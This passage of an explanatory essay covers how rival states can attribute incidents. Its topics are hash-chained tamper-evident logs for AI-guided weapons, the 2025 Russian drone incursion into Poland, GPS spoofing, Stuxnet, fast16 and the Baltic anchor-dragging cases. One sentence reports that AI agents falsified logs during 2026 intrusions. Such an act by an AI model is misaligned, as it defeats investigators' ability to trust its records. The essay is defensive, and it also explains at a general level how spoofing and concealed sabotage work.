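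Pakistan would still have had to trust the record. India would have had sole control of the launcher for days before a joint team arrived, and a government that had planned the launch could have rewritten the files in that time. Engineers can build tamper-evident logs that make such changes detectable.

The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest. If someone changes a single letter, the digest changes completely, and there is no known practical way to construct a different file that matches the old one. Each time the machine writes an entry, it calculates a digest from that entry and the previous digest together:

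digest of entry *n* = H(digest of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function. Each digest therefore depends on every entry before it. Suppose the software on the drone that rammed the patrol boat in the strait had recognised the boat. The navy later edits the log to make it look as if the software mistook the boat for a wave.

| Time | Original entry | Digest | Edited entry | New digest |
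|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Object ahead: patrol boat | 7c1e | Object ahead: wave | e82d |
| 02:14:09 | Turn to heading 085 | b04a | Turn to heading 085 | 5d60 |
| 02:14:15 | Increase speed to 30 knots | 19f3 | Increase speed to 30 knots | c70b |

(These digests are invented and shortened. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.) The navy changed only the first entry, but all three digests are different. The chain alone does not expose the forgery, because the navy can recalculate every digest and make the log consistent again. So the log's owner has to give the latest digest to the rival, or to a third party that both trust, before it has a reason to cheat. If the rival already holds 19f3, a log that ends in c70b is a fake. Sharing a digest reveals almost nothing, since nobody can reconstruct the log from it. Web browsers rely on public logs built on similar principles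 to catch fraudulent website certificates.

The interval between digests matters because the owner can falsify a log until it lodges the digest. If India had lodged one every hour, it would have had up to an hour after the launch to falsify the record of a flight that took less than seven minutes. A drone out of radio contact can't lodge a digest until it reconnects or somebody recovers it, so the records investigators care about are unprotected until then. A sealed recorder would reduce this risk, but the owner normally builds the recorder. The AI must also have no access to the recorder, since AI agents falsified logs during intrusions in 2026.

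For an AI system, the owner should also deposit a digest of the model before deployment. Investigators could then confirm that the model they receive is the one that was running, feed it the recorded sensor data and see whether it makes the same turn again. If the log also holds the software's settings and any random numbers it used, they may be able to reproduce the decision exactly, which no inquiry can do with the decision of a helmsman or the commander of an Indian missile launcher.

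### What a log leaves out

A log shows what a system did, but it may not include the order behind it. An officer could have verbally told the BrahMos crew to leave the connectors attached, and even a perfect log would show only that they were attached. With an AI system, the deliberate decision can be even further removed from the incident. The owner may have drawn the patrol area to include another country's boats, or trained the model to treat them as obstacles to push aside, and the log would show the system working normally. Investigators would also need the mission orders and training records, which governments guard at least as closely as the logs.

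The sensors may also have recorded false data. If an outsider broadcasts a fake satellite-navigation signal, the drone will log a position where it never was. The digests will still match, because they only show whether an entry was changed after the drone wrote it. Comparing the log with the rival's radar track can expose the error, but it can't identify who sent the signal.

Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle. The log of an advanced weapon shows how far its sensors see, what it ignores and how it chooses targets, which is what an enemy would need to defeat it. A variation on the method helps a little. The machine can make a separate digest of each entry, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and then chain the digests together. The owner can later share the whole chain but readable entries for only a few minutes. The rival can check that those entries are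 genuine and see how many others the owner kept back, but can't tell whether the owner withheld them to protect a sensor or to hide an order. In the BrahMos case, Pakistan had most reason to ask for the entry showing the missile's programmed target, which India would least have wanted to reveal.

### The example of civil aviation

Airliners have carried crash-proof recorders for decades, and an international treaty system determines who may read them. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. The convention does not apply to military aircraft. If these rules had applied to the BrahMos, Pakistan would have led the investigation with Indian experts present, which is more than it asked for.

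Civil inquiries also have an easier task. Their stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and usually everyone involved wants to know the cause because other aircraft may have the same fault. They work less well when a government is the suspect. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. Iran led the inquiry because the crash was on its territory, and foreign investigators attended the reading of the flight recorders in Paris. The final report blamed human error, and Ukraine and Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, dismissed it as inadequate. The recorders held good evidence about the aircraft, but the dispute was about what had happened in an Iranian missile battery. Other inquiries are also weaker when the suspect's own government leads them, as China did aboard the Yi Peng 3, a cargo ship suspected of damaging cables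 in the Baltic Sea.

### AI assurance between rivals

*Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) opens with the BrahMos launch and proposes that governments, including rivals, cooperate before any harm occurs, whereas a joint inquiry begins afterward. They would cooperate on AI assurance, the testing that gives people grounds to believe a system will behave as intended. Rivals rarely share anything that might improve each other's weapons, but Wallin and Reddie argue that a method for testing a neural network can usually be separated from the methods for making it perform well. They note that competing AI companies publish safety research while guarding their training data. They would begin with high-level rules, such as compliance with international law, and work through existing standards bodies, particularly the AI subcommittee run by the International Organization for Standardization and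 the International Electrotechnical Commission.

Their evidence that enemies can share technical data comes from nuclear arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had the United States and the Soviet Union exchange geological data about their test sites, and a later treaty on medium-range missiles provided for data exchanges every six months. Each side could compare the data with something physical, such as a seismic reading or a missile at a base. Software is harder to check because a government can demonstrate one version and deploy another. Lodging a digest of the approved model would help, but only if inspectors could later compare it with the model in a deployed weapon.

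Wallin and Reddie also want a channel for reporting AI incidents, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for nuclear emergencies, which has more than 1,000 registered users in over 150 countries. They expect it to give states a "quick and reliable signal" that an AI system has malfunctioned. A quick report would have improved on India's two days of silence. But the report would come from the government under suspicion, which could claim a malfunction just as quickly after a deliberate attack.

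Assurances of safety might even make a genuine accident harder to believe, as China's high opinion of American weapons technology did after the Belgrade embassy bombing. Pakistan could have cited Singh's praise of India's missile safety as a reason to doubt that the launch was an accident. Joint testing is still worth having if it prevents enough accidents, but test reports that list known failures would help an honest owner more than a simple certificate of safety. If foreign inspectors had already seen a drone confuse boats with waves, its owner would be easier to believe when claiming that this had happened again.

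## Russian drones over Poland and false satellite signals, 2025

Both sides in the war in Ukraine interfere with satellite navigation every day, and false satellite signals, which can corrupt a drone's log, are common around the war. When a drone from the war crosses into a third country, its owner may have sent it there or interference may have diverted it, and the wreck can look the same either way.

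On the night of 9–10 September 2025, more than 30 Russian drones entered Poland, a member of NATO. They followed programmed routes using satellite signals. AI seems to have played no part, but AI-guided aircraft often rely on the same signals.

### How a receiver works out its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light, almost 300,000 km a second, to get the distance. A signal from a GPS satellite directly overhead, about 20,000 km up, takes roughly 0.067 seconds. A timing error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

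The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a drone has a cheap quartz clock that can easily be wrong by more than a microsecond. The receiver therefore has to calculate its own clock error along with its position:

measured distance to satellite *i* = true distance to satellite *i* + (speed of light × clock error)

This leaves four unknowns, three for the position and one for the clock, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites.

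The clock error is the same in every equation, so delaying all the signals equally would change the receiver's calculated time but not its position. To move the calculated position, an attacker has to shift the signals by different amounts. If the signal from a satellite low in the east seems to arrive a microsecond late, and one from low in the west a microsecond early, the calculated position moves about 300 metres west.

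### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals carry less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt when they reach the ground, so even a small transmitter can overpower them. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, while spoofing replaces them with false signals that the receiver processes as real.

| | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the receiver | It loses the satellites and reports no position | It reports a false position as if it were true |
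| Effect on the drone | It relies on its motion sensors and drifts, or follows a fallback instruction | It steers accurately to the wrong place |
| Traces in the drone's log | More noise, then a gap in the positions | An unbroken track, perhaps with a sudden jump in position or time, or unusually strong signals |
| Traces outside the drone | Nearby ships, aircraft and monitoring stations lose the signal too | Others nearby may report impossible positions, and radar tracks disagree with the log |

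Skilled spoofers begin with false signals that match the real ones and then shift them gradually, so the drone's log shows no sudden jump in position. Investigators need a record that did not depend on satellites, such as the drone's gyroscope readings or another country's radar track. Some newer drones navigate by camera, which false radio signals cannot affect, although altered images may fool the software.

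Direction-finding equipment can often locate the transmitter and so establish who interfered, but it can't show what they intended. An air-defence crew that jams every signal around an oil port may only be trying to protect the port, and may not know where the drones will go instead.

No evidence of this kind has ever supported Iran's best-known claim of spoofing. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone that looked almost intact. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's control link, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said they had lost control of the drone and blamed a malfunction.

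A team at the University of Texas at Austin showed in 2012 that false signals could bring down a small civilian helicopter drone. This made Iran's account more plausible, but the team imitated unencrypted civilian signals, and American military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. The intact airframe is consistent with either a guided landing or a glide down after a fault. Iran had an obvious interest in claiming a technical triumph, and the United States would have been reluctant to admit one. The claim remains unverified because Iran has not released flight data that would let outsiders check it.

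### What flew into Poland

Russia was attacking Ukraine with several hundred drones when the first one crossed into Poland at about 11:30 p.m. The last crossed at around 6:30 a.m. Officials first counted 19 drones, then 21. In November, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz put the number at 23 (Euromaidan Press, *Poland revises drone threat assessment*, 2025). Polish prosecutors' final total was more than 30, found in 27 places.

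Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the investigators' findings. They concluded from the flight paths that the drones took off from mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied Ukraine. Several flew over Belarus on the way. One reached Mniszków in central Poland, 300 km from the Belarusian border, and another came down at Oleśno in the north, about 80 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Polish and allied aircraft shot down up to four, others fell when they ran out of fuel, and nobody was hurt.

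Accounts of the drones' payloads differ, but they would all be consistent if a few were armed. On 11 September prosecutors said the drones recovered in the Lublin region were Gerbera decoys and polystyrene models with no explosives, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025). The Gerbera is a cheap Russian drone that resembles the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone and can serve as a decoy to overload air defences. Klisz later objected to the "narrative" that these had been cardboard objects, and Euromaidan Press reported that the drones had carried explosives. Rzeczpospolita says most were unarmed and the payloads of those shot down are secret.

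Two days after the drones flew over Poland, the UN Security Council heard that they had reportedly caused damage in the village of Wyryki, where a house had lost its roof. Prosecutors later established that a missile from an allied F-35 had hit the house, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026), so the worst damage of the night was not evidence about the drones.

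### What the governments said

Pavel Muraveiko, chief of the Belarusian general staff, said the drones had lost their way because of jamming by both Russia and Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. He said Belarus had shot some of them down and had told Poland and Lithuania about others as they approached. A UN official confirmed the warning to Poland. The warning was useful, but an ally preparing an alibi for Russia might also have given it.

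Russia did not claim an accident. Its defence ministry said that it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, that the drones could not have reached Poland because their range was no more than 700 km, and that it was willing to consult the Polish defence ministry. The claim about range is hard to reconcile with Muraveiko's account, because if interference pushed Russian drones across Belarus into Poland, they must have had the range to get there.

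Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the incursion was no accident. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said there was "absolutely no indication" of an error and that the drones did not need to fly this route to reach Ukraine (Michigan Public, 2025).

President Donald Trump was less sure. His first response, which DW called ambiguous, came nearly half a day after the incursion. On 11 September he told reporters that the incursion "could have been a mistake". Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk replied that Poland would also have liked it to be a mistake, but that it wasn't and Poland knew that. Poland's representative repeated this at the Security Council the next day. The Polish government did not publish its evidence for this.

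A fourth explanation, that the incursion was a Ukrainian provocation, spread online. According to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), one analysis found that 38% of posts about the incursion gave this explanation, more than gave any other. Nothing in the prosecutors' published findings supports it, and the drones' flight paths lead back to Russian launch sites. A false belief that Ukraine was responsible would have benefited Russia, whoever launched the drones.

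### Weighing the evidence

The number of drones rules out a run of unrelated faults but not interference, although many commentators treated it as proof of intent. *Russia's drone incursions* (Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki, 2025) contrasts the 19 then reported with the one or two of earlier episodes. If drones strayed independently, that contrast would rule out accident. For example, if 400 drones flew on a given night and each had a one in 200 chance of straying into Poland, two would do so on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be practically zero. But one jamming transmitter can disrupt every drone that passes it, just as one software fault can affect a whole fleet, so 30 strays in a night could have a single cause.

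A common heading would have the same weakness. Drones programmed with the same route fly the same course, but so may drones that lose their signals in the same place and carry straight on. The published evidence for a common heading is also thin. *What were Russian Gerbera drones really looking for in Poland*, published by the Ukrainian government-run outlet United24 Media, notes that five drones fell along a line between Biała Podlaska and Parczew, where several main roads run. The other crash sites are scattered over five provinces, and a drone that runs out of fuel may not fall near its target.

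Interference less easily explains how far the drones flew. A ground transmitter can reach a drone flying at 1,000 metres only within about 130 km, because the Earth's curvature blocks the signal beyond that. The drone that fell at Mniszków had travelled 300 km from the Belarusian border, and Gerberas fly at around 160 km/h, so it should have been out of range of any ground transmitter in Belarus or Ukraine for about the last hour of its flight. A working receiver would normally have found the real satellites again, and the autopilot would have turned the drone back towards its programmed target. Perhaps the receiver never recovered, or the drone was programmed to fly straight on after losing its position. Interference from Kaliningrad might also account for the drone at Oleśno, but that interference probably would not have reached Mniszków.

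Cherevko (2025), in *Russian Gerbera drones reach Poland due to additional fuel tanks*, cites a Ukrainian analyst known as Colonel GSh, who said that the drones in Poland also had a second fuel tank in the nose that extended their range beyond the standard 700 km. Militarnyi's *Russia Equipped Drones for Poland Incursion With Extra Fuel Tanks* describes the tanks as flexible bags made of a multilayer polymer. If the analyst is right, Russia's argument about range fails. The argument was already weak because the western edge of the Bryansk region is only about 550 km from Poland, although the deepest crash sites were well beyond 700 km.

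The tanks are weaker evidence of the intended target, because a decoy also needs more fuel if it accompanies attack drones to western Ukraine or takes a roundabout route to avoid air defences. They would be strong evidence of a plan to enter Poland if only the drones that went there had them, but weak evidence if Gerberas that fell in Ukraine had them too.

Some of the drones contained SIM cards from Polish mobile operators. With a modem, such a card could let a drone send data or its location over the Polish network, which suggests that somebody expected it to come within range of Polish masts. However, Rzeczpospolita notes that a Ukrainian site had reported modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards two months earlier. The cards may have been a test for the September flight or a way to send data over Ukrainian networks, where foreign cards can roam.

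The best evidence would be the routes stored in the drones' memory. A final waypoint in Ukraine would suggest that the drone had strayed, while one in Poland would mean that somebody had chosen Poland, with or without permission from Moscow. Any such findings are secret. A deputy defence minister told parliament only that military police had secured debris at 24 locations and that the detailed analysis was classified (Bejda, 2026). Prosecutors closed the investigation in October 2026, unable to identify who had ordered or directed the flight. The answer to whether the flight was a test or a stray raid is in the secret part of the file, but Rzeczpospolita has learned that investigators lean towards a deliberate test of Polish procedures, which would also make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles.

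That seems the most likely explanation, because the drones flew deep into Poland with extra fuel and Russia's denial does not fit the facts. It is less certain that every drone was part of the plan, since a few fell close to the border and could have strayed during the same raid. As with the Indian missile, the lack of explosives in most of the drones is better evidence against an attack than against a deliberate flight.

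Poland and NATO could act before knowing whether the drones had strayed, because their responses made sense either way. Poland shot down drones that seemed dangerous and called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. On 12 September, the alliance launched an operation to strengthen its eastern air defences.

### Ukrainian drones over Finland and the Baltic states

In 2026 NATO countries faced the same problem with a friendly state's drones. Ukraine was attacking the Russian oil ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk, close to Estonia and Finland, and some of its drones crossed the border. By December Estonia had counted 39 entries into its airspace on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit the chimney of a power station.

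Finland did the most to establish the cause. Four armed Ukrainian drones had fallen there in March and April, all in uninhabited places. Finnish police and border guards examined them, studied monitoring data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine. In September they concluded that strong interference with satellite signals over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had diverted drones aimed at Russia, according to Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*, which draws on news-agency accounts. Ukraine had apologised for the incidents and suggested the same cause.

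Signal interference on the night of an incident is weak evidence by itself that a drone strayed by accident. If jamming covered the gulf on 95 nights out of 100, investigators would almost always find it, even when the owner had sent the drone there on purpose, so finding it would barely change the odds of an accident. The Finnish conclusion is more convincing because it also draws on the wrecks and on Ukraine's cooperation, and because Ukraine was attacking obvious targets nearby at the time.

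Russia was interfering with satellite signals to protect its ports, much as Ukraine jams or spoofs Russian drones to protect its cities. If Ukrainian interference did turn some of the drones towards Poland in September 2025, it was lawful self-defence with a dangerous side effect. Such interference is common enough to be a plausible excuse when drones cross a border, and a state that wants to probe its neighbour's defences can send drones on a night when it knows there will be jamming.

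Kyiv goes further and accuses Russia of deliberately redirecting Ukrainian drones towards Finland and the Baltic states, according to UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone*. That would be a third-party provocation, in which Russia tries to make Ukraine's supporters blame Ukraine. Jamming could send a drone across a border but could hardly aim it, so proving this would require evidence that spoofing repeatedly steered drones to chosen places. The Finnish finding of interference is not such evidence. Russia in turn accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks.

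Estonia is more cautious than Kyiv about the cause. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, mentions route-setting errors as well as Russian action. He says that Ukraine denies using Estonian airspace deliberately and that the surviving drone parts have not contradicted this. The lack of contrary evidence does not prove the denial.

The NATO governments were far more willing to accept an accident from Ukraine than from Russia. In May 2026 a drone exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, Latvia. Latvian officials thought it was probably Ukrainian, but they summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires to protest. The Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026) reports that NATO countries blame Russia for these incidents because it started the war. That argument is about responsibility for the danger, and it would hold even if a Ukrainian officer had typed in the wrong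 coordinates.

There are good reasons for the difference. Ukraine depends on these countries for help, would gain nothing by hitting them, and cooperated with the Finnish investigators. But the same governments would find it politically awkward to accuse Ukraine. After 39 entries into Estonia, Ukraine also knows that some of its drones will stray, so it has chosen to run that risk even if each entry is an accident.

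Trust did not prevent the incidents from causing harm. The drones in Latvia contributed to the fall of its government. Finland condemned another incursion in May and sent up fighters and helicopters, but did not fire because the drones were close to the Russian border. In Estonia, a Romanian fighter shot down a drone.

Identifying a drone correctly may not reveal who sent it. Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, has warned that Russia holds many captured Ukrainian drones and could fly them into Poland, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards*. Latvian officials considered the same possibility after the May incident. The wreck of a captured drone would be entirely Ukrainian, so investigators would need radar tracks back to the launch site or Ukraine's own flight records to determine who launched it.

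### Two readings of the same missile

Poland has judged the intent behind similar Russian missile incidents differently. On 30 July 2026 a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile crashed and exploded at Tarnawa-Kolonia, and Tusk saw no reason to think that Poland was the target, according to The Irish Times' *Nato says it will ‘defend territory’ after Russian missile crashes in Poland* (2026). On 20 November three missiles of the same type fell in the south-east during another large attack on Ukraine, and Tusk said the incident looked like an intentional provocation.

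Tusk's reason, according to Defence24's *Not drones. Three Kh-101 missiles struck Poland*, was that the missiles came down close to military exercises by the "coalition of the willing", the countries offering to support Ukraine's security. Prosecutors found that a Russian factory had made all three in the last quarter of 2026, which identifies the owner but is no evidence of intent. The number of missiles is not conclusive either, because three from one raid could share a navigation error. The location is better evidence, but its strength depends on how often Russian missiles pass that way when there is no exercise.

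### Whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation

Poland shot down Russian drones without provoking a military response, as research by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg would predict. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he had teams of national-security professionals play through crises in which another country shot down one of their aircraft. Some teams lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone, but the scenarios were otherwise the same. The teams that lost a drone tended to retaliate less forcefully, mainly because no crew had been killed or captured.

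In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments published conflicting positions for the drone and disagreed on whether it had entered Iranian airspace. Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off. He said that it would have made a big difference if there had been a person aboard. He also said he found it hard to believe the shooting was intentional, suggesting a mistake before anyone had proved one, as he did again in 2025.

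Players in a wargame do not face voters or real losses, and one American decision is weak evidence. Russia may also have had special reasons to ignore the loss of a few cheap decoys that it denied sending. If governments do tolerate losing drones, they may become more willing to send them where they would not risk a pilot, so there could be more incidents even if each is less dangerous.

Lin-Greenberg's result applies to the country that loses the drone and does not predict restraint from a country that a drone has harmed. In the imagined collision in the strait, the navy might accept the loss of its vessel calmly, but the other side might not show the same restraint after the deaths of three sailors.

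## Sabotage that looks like breakdown in Stuxnet and the Baltic Sea cable cases

When a missile or drone comes down across a border, the victim knows at once that a foreign weapon is involved, but sabotage of a factory machine can look like an ordinary breakdown. Neither Stuxnet nor the Baltic Sea incidents involved AI, but in both it was hard to tell sabotage from accident. Stuxnet, a computer program, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant from about 2007, and for most of three years the engineers there did not know that software was to blame. In the Baltic Sea, ships' anchors have broken cables and a gas pipeline since 2023 in ways that looked like sabotage, but investigators have struggled to show that anyone did it deliberately.

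### How Stuxnet hid the damage

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, whose thin rotors spin about 1,000 times a second. Small industrial computers called controllers regulate the centrifuges, and the operators' screens show what the controllers report. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, Stuxnet was written to change the code on such controllers and hide the changes from the operator.

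The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge* describes two attacks. The earlier and more complex one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges to damage the rotors, while the operators' screens replayed a recording of normal readings. The later one drove the rotors well above their normal speed for about 15 minutes, left them alone for several weeks, and then slowed them almost to a stop before returning them to normal. The operators again saw false readings that looked normal, and a tamper-evident log would only have preserved them.

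American officials later told The New York Times that the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or their own incompetence. They said the Iranians searched whole groups of machines for signs of sabotage, dismissed some staff, and eventually posted people in the plant to report by radio what they saw. Posting people there made sense because they could watch the centrifuges without relying on the controllers' readings. But the officials were describing their own success, and the Iranian engineers have not published their version.

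An innocent explanation was easy to believe because the Iranian centrifuge, the IR-1, often broke without sabotage (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*). UN inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and by 18 February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 out of service. If one IR-1 in ten normally failed each year, the engineers should have expected about 220 failures in those three months, less than a quarter of the number removed. Bad luck alone would not explain so large a difference, but a batch of faulty parts could.

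The estimate that Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges is based mainly on the timing and unusual number of failures. Iran has never published its own count.

### How outsiders identified the attack

Zetter writes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that Stuxnet was discovered only after it spread beyond Natanz and made other computers crash. A security firm in Belarus found it in June 2010 while examining an Iranian customer's computers, which kept restarting. Researchers elsewhere then reverse-engineered it.

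Stuxnet had infected many thousands of computers but was harmless to nearly all of them. It altered a controller only if it detected a particular arrangement of equipment, including motor drives running at speeds that few industries other than uranium enrichment use. Its code was also written for machines in groups of 164, the size of a group at Natanz. On 16 September 2010 Ralph Langner and two colleagues in Hamburg published their conclusion that Stuxnet was a targeted attack on Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Langner Group's *Stuxnet analysis by Langner*, for months nobody wanted to believe it.

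The code left no reasonable doubt about intent, because it searched for one plant's centrifuges and falsified their readings, but it did not identify its author. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, and The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* quotes the head of Iran's atomic energy agency saying that "Westerners sent a virus" to the country's nuclear sites.

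Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged the operation. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about it, said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that "it was the US and Israel". In her account, President George W. Bush authorised the sabotage after seeing the results of a test in early 2006, and a Dutch mole secretly installed the program at Natanz in autumn 2007. Much of the public case rests on officials who spoke anonymously, but the American government's prosecution of a retired general, James Cartwright, supports it. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to lying to investigators about his contacts with journalists who had reported on secret operations against Iran.

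### Wrong answers from fast16

A second program may have hidden its effects for much longer. In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, which dates from 2005 and corrupted engineers' calculations rather than breaking machines as Stuxnet did. Symantec's *Fast16*, published the following month, confirmed that the malware targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial programs for simulating events such as car crashes and explosions.

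The malware fast16 reduced some of a simulation's results, including the pressure, only when the simulation involved high explosives squeezing a material to a density that uranium reaches in the implosion of a nuclear weapon. A car crash simulation on the same infected computer would have given the right answer. Fast16 resembles a backdoor in an AI model, which also stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, but fast16 was ordinary code that researchers could read line by line.

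An engineer who gets a puzzling result will usually rerun the calculation on another computer. Fast16 copied itself across the local network, so the second computer would give the same wrong answer. The SentinelOne researchers believe the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (The Hacker News, 2026). A matching result from a second computer is useful evidence only if the same attacker could not have reached both computers.

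Specialists disagree about how convincing the false results were. David Albright, a physicist who has long studied Iran's nuclear programme, told Zetter that engineers would probably not have noticed if the program lowered values by 1 to 5%. Symantec found code that could eventually cut some values to a tenth or a hundredth of their correct size, and thinks an expert might have noticed the inconsistency. Both could be right, because some of the reductions began small and grew as the simulated material became denser.

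Fast16 contained adjustments for up to ten versions of the simulation software. The attackers seem to have added one for an older version after adding one for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the users went back to the older version after seeing strange results, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. If so, the users noticed that something was wrong but blamed the software. This is a guess based on the order of the code, and Symantec says the users' reaction remains unclear.

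The evidence about fast16's target and author is thinner than for Stuxnet. Albright's institute considers Iran a credible target, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, but Albright does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Fast16 is linked to the United States because one of the hacking tools leaked from the National Security Agency in 2017 mentions it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* notes. That suggests the agency knew of the malware, and perhaps that it or an ally wrote it.

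### The dragged anchor of the Yi Peng 3

On 17 and 18 November 2024, two data cables broke in the Baltic Sea, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Sweden and Lithuania. The Yi Peng 3, a Chinese-flagged bulk carrier, was passing over each cable at the time of its break.

gCaptain's *Russia now primary suspect in Yi Peng 3 Baltic Sea cable incident* reports that the German Coast Guard sent an underwater vehicle to the Finnish–German cable and found damage consistent with a dragged anchor and a deep furrow in the seabed. The ship's port anchor was bent. AP's *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea* (2025) reports that Swedish investigators later concluded that the anchor had dragged for a day and a half over 180 nautical miles (more than 330 km).

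The ship stopped for five weeks in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. It was outside territorial waters, where a ship normally answers only to the country whose flag it flies. According to the Swedish National China Centre (2025), it ignored Swedish requests to return to Swedish waters. On 19 December China let representatives of Sweden, Finland, Germany and Denmark aboard. Chinese officials ran the investigation while the Swedes observed, and Swedish police said they would take "no investigative measures" on board, as DW reported. China also prohibited criminal investigations and the recording of interviews, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025).

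Investigators visited the ship 32 days after the first cable broke. A ship's black box records its speed, position and the voices on the bridge, but even current models are only required to keep 30 days of data. Unless someone had saved the recording, the black box could have overwritten it before they arrived. The visit was short, and the investigators told Lloyd's List that bad weather had made them rush some of their work.

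The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority published its report on 15 April 2025. The authority could not determine with certainty whether the damage was intentional, because it lacked time and access to electronic evidence, according to Capacity's *Sweden finds no proof Chinese ship cut Baltic cables on purpose* (2025).

According to The Record, the authority considered two scenarios. In one, the crew released the anchor on purpose to damage cables. This would have been dangerous, because releasing an anchor at sea can injure whoever is working the windlass, the machine that raises and lowers the chain. In the other, the crew had not secured the anchor properly and it fell by itself. The undamaged windlass and chain box count somewhat against the second scenario, because a chain running out freely would probably have hit something. So does the duration, since one expert told Lloyd's List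 that it was "highly implausible" for a crew to miss a dragging anchor for a day and a half. The ship dragged the anchor 180 nautical miles in that time, an average of about 5 knots, which is slow for a ship of this kind, although weather or a stop could partly explain it.

Jonas Bäckstrand, who led the Swedish inquiry, said that much pointed to an accident, according to Maritime Danmark's *Ingen beviser mod Yi Peng 3*. He added that anyone who did it deliberately would do it in a way that limited the chance of discovery. An inspection that finds no sign of sabotage is therefore hard to interpret. The investigators had also been unable to look in the most useful places.

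Several headlines nonetheless reported that Sweden had found no evidence of intent. This was accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for an acquittal. The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Report Fails to Find Evidence of Sabotage by Chinese Bulker* (2025) notes that Swedish prosecutors continued their own investigation despite the finding.

Even proof that the crew dropped the anchor deliberately would not have shown who wanted it dropped. The ship had come from a Russian port, and some Western investigators suspected that Russian intelligence had recruited the captain. The Kremlin denied any involvement. If the investigators were right, the Chinese government might have known no more about the plan than the Swedes did, but it might still have had its own reasons to keep foreign police off a Chinese ship.

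### A ship whose crew could prove an accident

Sweden had a much easier case two months later, when a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke on 26 January 2025. Swedish authorities seized the Vezhen, a Bulgarian-owned ship registered in Malta. They interrogated people, examined the scene, analysed the black box and obtained video of an anchor that had dropped from its bracket. The ship broke the cable, according to the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Prosecutor revokes decision on seized ship*. The cause was bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025). Prosecutors released the ship on 3 February, eight days after the break.

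Sweden investigated the Yi Peng 3 and the Vezhen within a few months of each other, after both ships had dragged an anchor over a cable. It reached a firm answer only about the Vezhen, which it found had caused the damage by accident. The main reason was probably that it had better access to the evidence in that case. It was also lucky that the Vezhen had a camera pointing at its anchor, since many ships don't. And a real accident is somewhat easier to prove than real sabotage, because a ship's black box could record saboteurs discussing their plan, but they could also take care to say nothing incriminating.

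### The pipeline, the power cable and the courts

The first of these incidents damaged China's reputation the most. On 8 October 2023 something tore open the Balticconnector, a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and data cables nearby also broke. Finnish police raised a six-tonne anchor from beside the pipeline and found traces showing that it had touched the pipe. The Newnew Polar Bear, a Chinese-owned container ship registered in Hong Kong, had passed over the pipeline at the time, and later photographs showed it with an anchor missing. It sailed through Russian waters to China before the Finns could board it.

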